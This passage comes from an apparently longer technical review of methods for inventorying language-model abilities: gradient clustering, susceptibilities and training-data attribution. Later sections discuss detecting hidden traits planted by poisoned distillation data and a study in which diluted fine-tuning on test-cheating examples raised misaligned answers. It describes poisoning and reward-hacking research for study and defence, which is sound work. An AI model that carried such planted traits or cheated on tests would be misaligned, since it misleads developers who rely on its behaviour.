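The first two steps use the influence formula but leave out the inverse Hessian and scale both gradients. Here both gradients come from ordinary text, so nobody has to write a query.

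Most of the clusters involve predicting one particular token. Michaud and colleagues read through the clusters and found that the predictions in each one usually also shared a reason. Some clusters are more abstract, such as one in which the model continues numerical sequences and the predicted tokens are many different numbers.

Besides reading the clusters, Michaud and colleagues had one indirect check on them. Their theory assumes that the k-th most used skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α + 1). If a model has learned the first n skills, its loss is then above its limit by an amount proportional to n^−α. They estimated α = 0.083 from the losses of Pythia models of different sizes, so the cluster sizes should fall off with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24. However, they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and got similar curves from a toy model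 with a lot of noise, so the agreement is weak evidence that the clusters are real skills.

The algorithm also assumes that each prediction uses a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic. Suppose one skill gives gradients in the direction (1, 0) and another in the direction (0, 1). A token that needs both equally has a gradient along (1, 1), and its similarity to each group is 0.75, but the algorithm must put it in one of them. Most tokens probably use more than one skill, since Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than just one.

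Clustering can also easily miss rare skills. A skill that matters for one token in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 tokens, and one appearance can't form a cluster. Larger samples quickly require much more computation, because a million tokens form 500 billion pairs. Choosing tokens that the model already predicts well also leaves out any ability that is still developing.

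The theory does suggest a way to forecast abilities. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, the skill should appear once the corpus is large enough to contain them. For instance, a skill that helps with one token in 100 million and needs 10,000 examples would require a corpus of a trillion tokens. But a developer could make this forecast only for a skill they had already named, because they would have to estimate how often it occurs.

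Marks and colleagues later used sparse autoencoders to find the internal circuits behind clusters made with this technique, according to *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

### Replacing the list of abilities with a list of parts

Gordon and colleagues themselves grouped tokens by their susceptibilities, a measure that *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for small language models. A susceptibility estimates how one part of a network would respond if a particular token, in a particular context, counted for slightly more in training:

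χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss over all text, and φ is a measurement tied to one component of the network. The covariance is over random parameter settings w near the trained values. The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues use almost the same calculation, with the loss on a query in place of φ.

That substitution removes the need for a list of abilities. Gordon and colleagues use attention heads as the components. These are the units that make up the attention layers, and anyone can list them from the model's design. Each token in context then gets a vector with one number per head.

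They computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 collections of text, using a model with 14 million parameters called Pythia-14M. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched the resulting network for groups with low conductance:

conductance = links leaving the group / all link ends in the group

If the tokens in a group have 1,000 link ends between them and 200 lead outside, the conductance is 0.2. A random group scores close to 1. The search found 510 clusters, including these:

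| What the tokens have in common | Examples |
|---|---|
| Variable names after a multiplication sign | h, u, y |
| Auxiliary verbs after a subject | will, must, should |
| Prepositions after a passive verb | to, on, by |
| Words that introduce a conclusion | thus, therefore |
| Minutes in a time of day | the 00 in 12:00 |
| Names in HTML closing tags | span, a |

The clusters can separate tokens that are spelled the same. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics. Another cluster contains line breaks in text with a limited line length, and Michaud and colleagues had found a similar one using gradients. This agreement offers some reassurance, although the two methods are mathematically related.

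Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by treating each token's vector as a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the text:

χ(token) = Σ (how far a pattern explains the token) × (the model's response to that pattern) − a constant

The weights depend only on the text, while the responses depend on the model. If the model doesn't respond to a pattern, two tokens that differ only in that pattern get nearly the same vector, so they can't be told apart. On this account, the clusters reflect distinctions the model has learned, which sorting the text alone would not show.

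The language model Claude Opus 4.5 named the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the names. They also read 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that for most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. To compare the clusters with another method's results, they looked for matching features from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model and found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters. A cluster without a match may still be real, because several autoencoder features can explain the same token, while the clustering puts each token in only one group.

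The original clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the vectors with larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched those models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. The larger models can do more than Pythia-14M, so the number of clusters does not equal the number of abilities. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the parameters of larger models are harder to sample and that responses to more patterns may blur the groups together.

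Most of the vectors near the centre of the data form one dense mass. The algorithm repeatedly encounters this mass but rejects it because its conductance is too high, so the search would also miss any ability whose tokens lie there.

Much of the later work on susceptibilities aims at steering training. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to measure how extra weight on a token would shift a model's internal structure, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies them to preference data to try to remove biases from reward models. The experiments in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always use the loss on some dataset as the measurement φ, so researchers must again choose what to measure.

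### From a part of the model to its training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also started from the model's parts, but traced each part back to the training text. Their method replaces the query's loss with a probe, f, a score for how well one internal unit does its job:

∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Apart from the sign, this estimates how giving a training sample z more weight would change the unit's performance. The gradients and the Hessian cover only the unit's own parameters. Concept Influence makes a similar substitution for traits, using a direction in the model's activations as the target.

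The main tests traced induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". For Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, Chen and colleagues scored all the text from the period of training when these heads formed, then repeated that period with some of the data changed.

Removing at most 10% of the samples, chosen for their high scores, delayed the formation of the heads or weakened them during that period. Duplicating high-scoring samples made the heads form faster. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect.

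The high-scoring text was mostly repetitive material such as XML and LaTeX code. One sample was just the string "Aczg" over and over, which a developer cleaning a corpus might well delete as rubbish. Chen and colleagues then measured in-context learning, the ability to make better predictions by using earlier text, with this score:

loss on the 500th token − average loss on the first 50 tokens

A more negative score means the model gains more from the earlier text. In-context learning improved when the data changes strengthened the induction heads and got worse when the changes weakened them. This links the repetitive text to an ability that its content doesn't suggest, although something else about the text could have affected both the heads and in-context learning.

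No particular sample was necessary for the heads to form, which is another case of overdetermination. The heads still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the samples in the period. The models with and without the high-scoring text eventually reached similar scores, so the text affected when the heads formed more than whether they did.

They also automated the step from examples to a description. They gave a language model the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest Pythia model, and it described their patterns and wrote programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four model sizes. Checking whether a description produces useful new data is a stricter test than checking whether it sounds right to a reader.

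But researchers had to know about induction heads first. They had described these heads by 2022 and already had a way to score them, whereas an unfamiliar head has no ready-made test. Checking which heads depend on the same text could partly get around this. The high-scoring samples for one induction head overlapped strongly with those for other induction heads, and much less with those for three heads chosen arbitrarily. Grouping heads by shared sources could therefore suggest which ones have related functions, though not what those functions are, much as shared indirect evidence grouped some of the grammatical constructions described earlier.

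### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

Hidden traits are useful for testing attribution because researchers already know the trait and can check whether a method finds it without being given it. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) presents GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying such a trait from the training data. The paper focuses on distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. The student can pick up unwanted traits even after developers filter out the answers that obviously show them. A language model can find the responsible text if the trait is visible in it, but this is much harder when the signal is faint and spread over the whole dataset.

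They tested the method on datasets from earlier work called Phantom Transfer, which come in poisoned and clean versions. The details that follow on the set-up and results are less certain than the rest, because they come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model. The teacher and the student were both Gemma 3 12B. The teacher answered ordinary prompts under instructions to like Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart.

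GradDiff looks for differences in gradients and outputs a set of labelled features inside the model. According to Barlark, the labels were US politics, Soviet history, devotional language and British spelling. All four fit the hidden subject. A similar method based on activations gave labels that were less clearly related to it.

The result of four out of four is encouraging, but none of the labels describes the trait itself. "Soviet history" could fit a model that admires Stalin, one that condemns him, or one that was only trained on a lot of text about the period. A person still has to guess the behaviour and test for it.

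The test's reliance on clean twins is a bigger limitation. Because the paired answers come from the same model, nearly everything the two datasets share cancels out, leaving the trait. A developer with a new dataset has no such twin. Answers from a different teacher would also differ in length, style and accuracy, and those differences could easily be larger than the one the trait makes. Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues consider the test unrealistically favourable, and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

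The model before training can serve as the baseline instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that simple tools could reveal the subject. This method needs no clean dataset, but it works only after training. It also benefits from the narrow subject. Pretraining teaches a model thousands of things at once, and a single comparison would mix them together.

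The dataset may sometimes contain no hidden signal to find. One hypothesis in *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, a discussion of inherited traits in assistants, is that fine-tuning data determines which persona from pretraining a model adopts. Under this hypothesis, the model also takes on that persona's other traits, including ones that never appear in the fine-tuning data. Comparing datasets might identify the persona, but finding the trait would require knowing what pretraining had taught the model about that persona.

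An effect can also depend on a combination of datasets. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%.

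Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the special prompt always occur together, and the regression links the behaviour to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so the regression links the behaviour to the prompt instead. Inspecting either dataset alone would not reveal the effect. Neither would gradients taken at a single point in training, because the gradient on a mixture is the weighted average of the gradients on its parts.

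### From clusters to an inventory

An inventory of abilities would list things that a person could ask a model to do. Each of these methods produces something less than that and relies on a person for the rest:

| Method | What it produces | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | Groups of predicted tokens | The number of groups and a name for each |
| Susceptibility clusters | Groups of tokens that affect the same parts of the model | The sample of text, the cut-off for a group and a check of the names |
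| Mechanistic Data Attribution | A ranking of training samples for one internal unit | The unit and a measure of how well it works |
| GradDiff | Labelled features that set one dataset apart | A clean dataset and a guess at the behaviour |

A language model can do much of the naming, as it did for Gordon and colleagues. But a good name for a group of examples may not name an ability. For example, "words that introduce a conclusion" describes where the model being studied predicts "therefore", but doesn't show whether that model can tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

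The number of entries in each list is partly a choice, so neither list can be used to settle whether adding and subtracting are two abilities or one. Michaud and colleagues had to set the number in advance, and they tried many values because they had no principled way to pick one. In the susceptibility study, the search determined the number, but the result depended on the conductance threshold and how many neighbours each token was linked to. Gordon and colleagues found their results robust to reasonable changes in these settings, although the boundaries between clusters could move.

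Both sets of clusters are also based on how a model predicts existing text, so they can't include behaviour that appears only on prompts unlike anything in the sample, such as naming the real city behind an invented label. Rare abilities are probably missing too, even in familiar kinds of text. An ability that mattered for one token in 100,000 would account for about eight of the 780,000 tokens that Gordon and colleagues used, and the smallest cluster among their printed examples has 60.

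The most serious gap is between the small patterns that attribution finds and the abilities people care about. Gordon and colleagues describe their clusters as relatively low-level, though they found that some form chains. To write an HTML tag with an attribute and then close it, a model passes through separate clusters for the opening bracket, the tag's name, the attribute, the equals sign, the closing bracket, the start of the closing tag and the name inside it. Anyone who knows HTML can recognise that chain as part of writing a web page. Without such knowledge there would be too many combinations to check, since 510 clusters form about 130,000 pairs and 22 million sets of three. Even with a complete list of clusters, it would be hard to work out which larger abilities a model has.

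These methods are more useful for suggesting abilities to test. Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Gordon and colleagues report using a cluster to predict an untested ability and then testing the model for it, but doing so would be straightforward. For example, the cluster of numerical sequences suggests testing the model on sequences that go down, skip by seven or use numbers written as words. The results would show whether the model had learned a general rule or only the common cases.

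A lead can also make a rare behaviour much easier to find. By the earlier calculation, a behaviour that appears in one prompt in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random prompts to find with 95% confidence. If the tester uses a label such as "Soviet history" to choose prompts, and the behaviour appears in one in ten of them, about 30 are enough. This works only if the label is right, but testing a wrong one would waste only a few dozen prompts.
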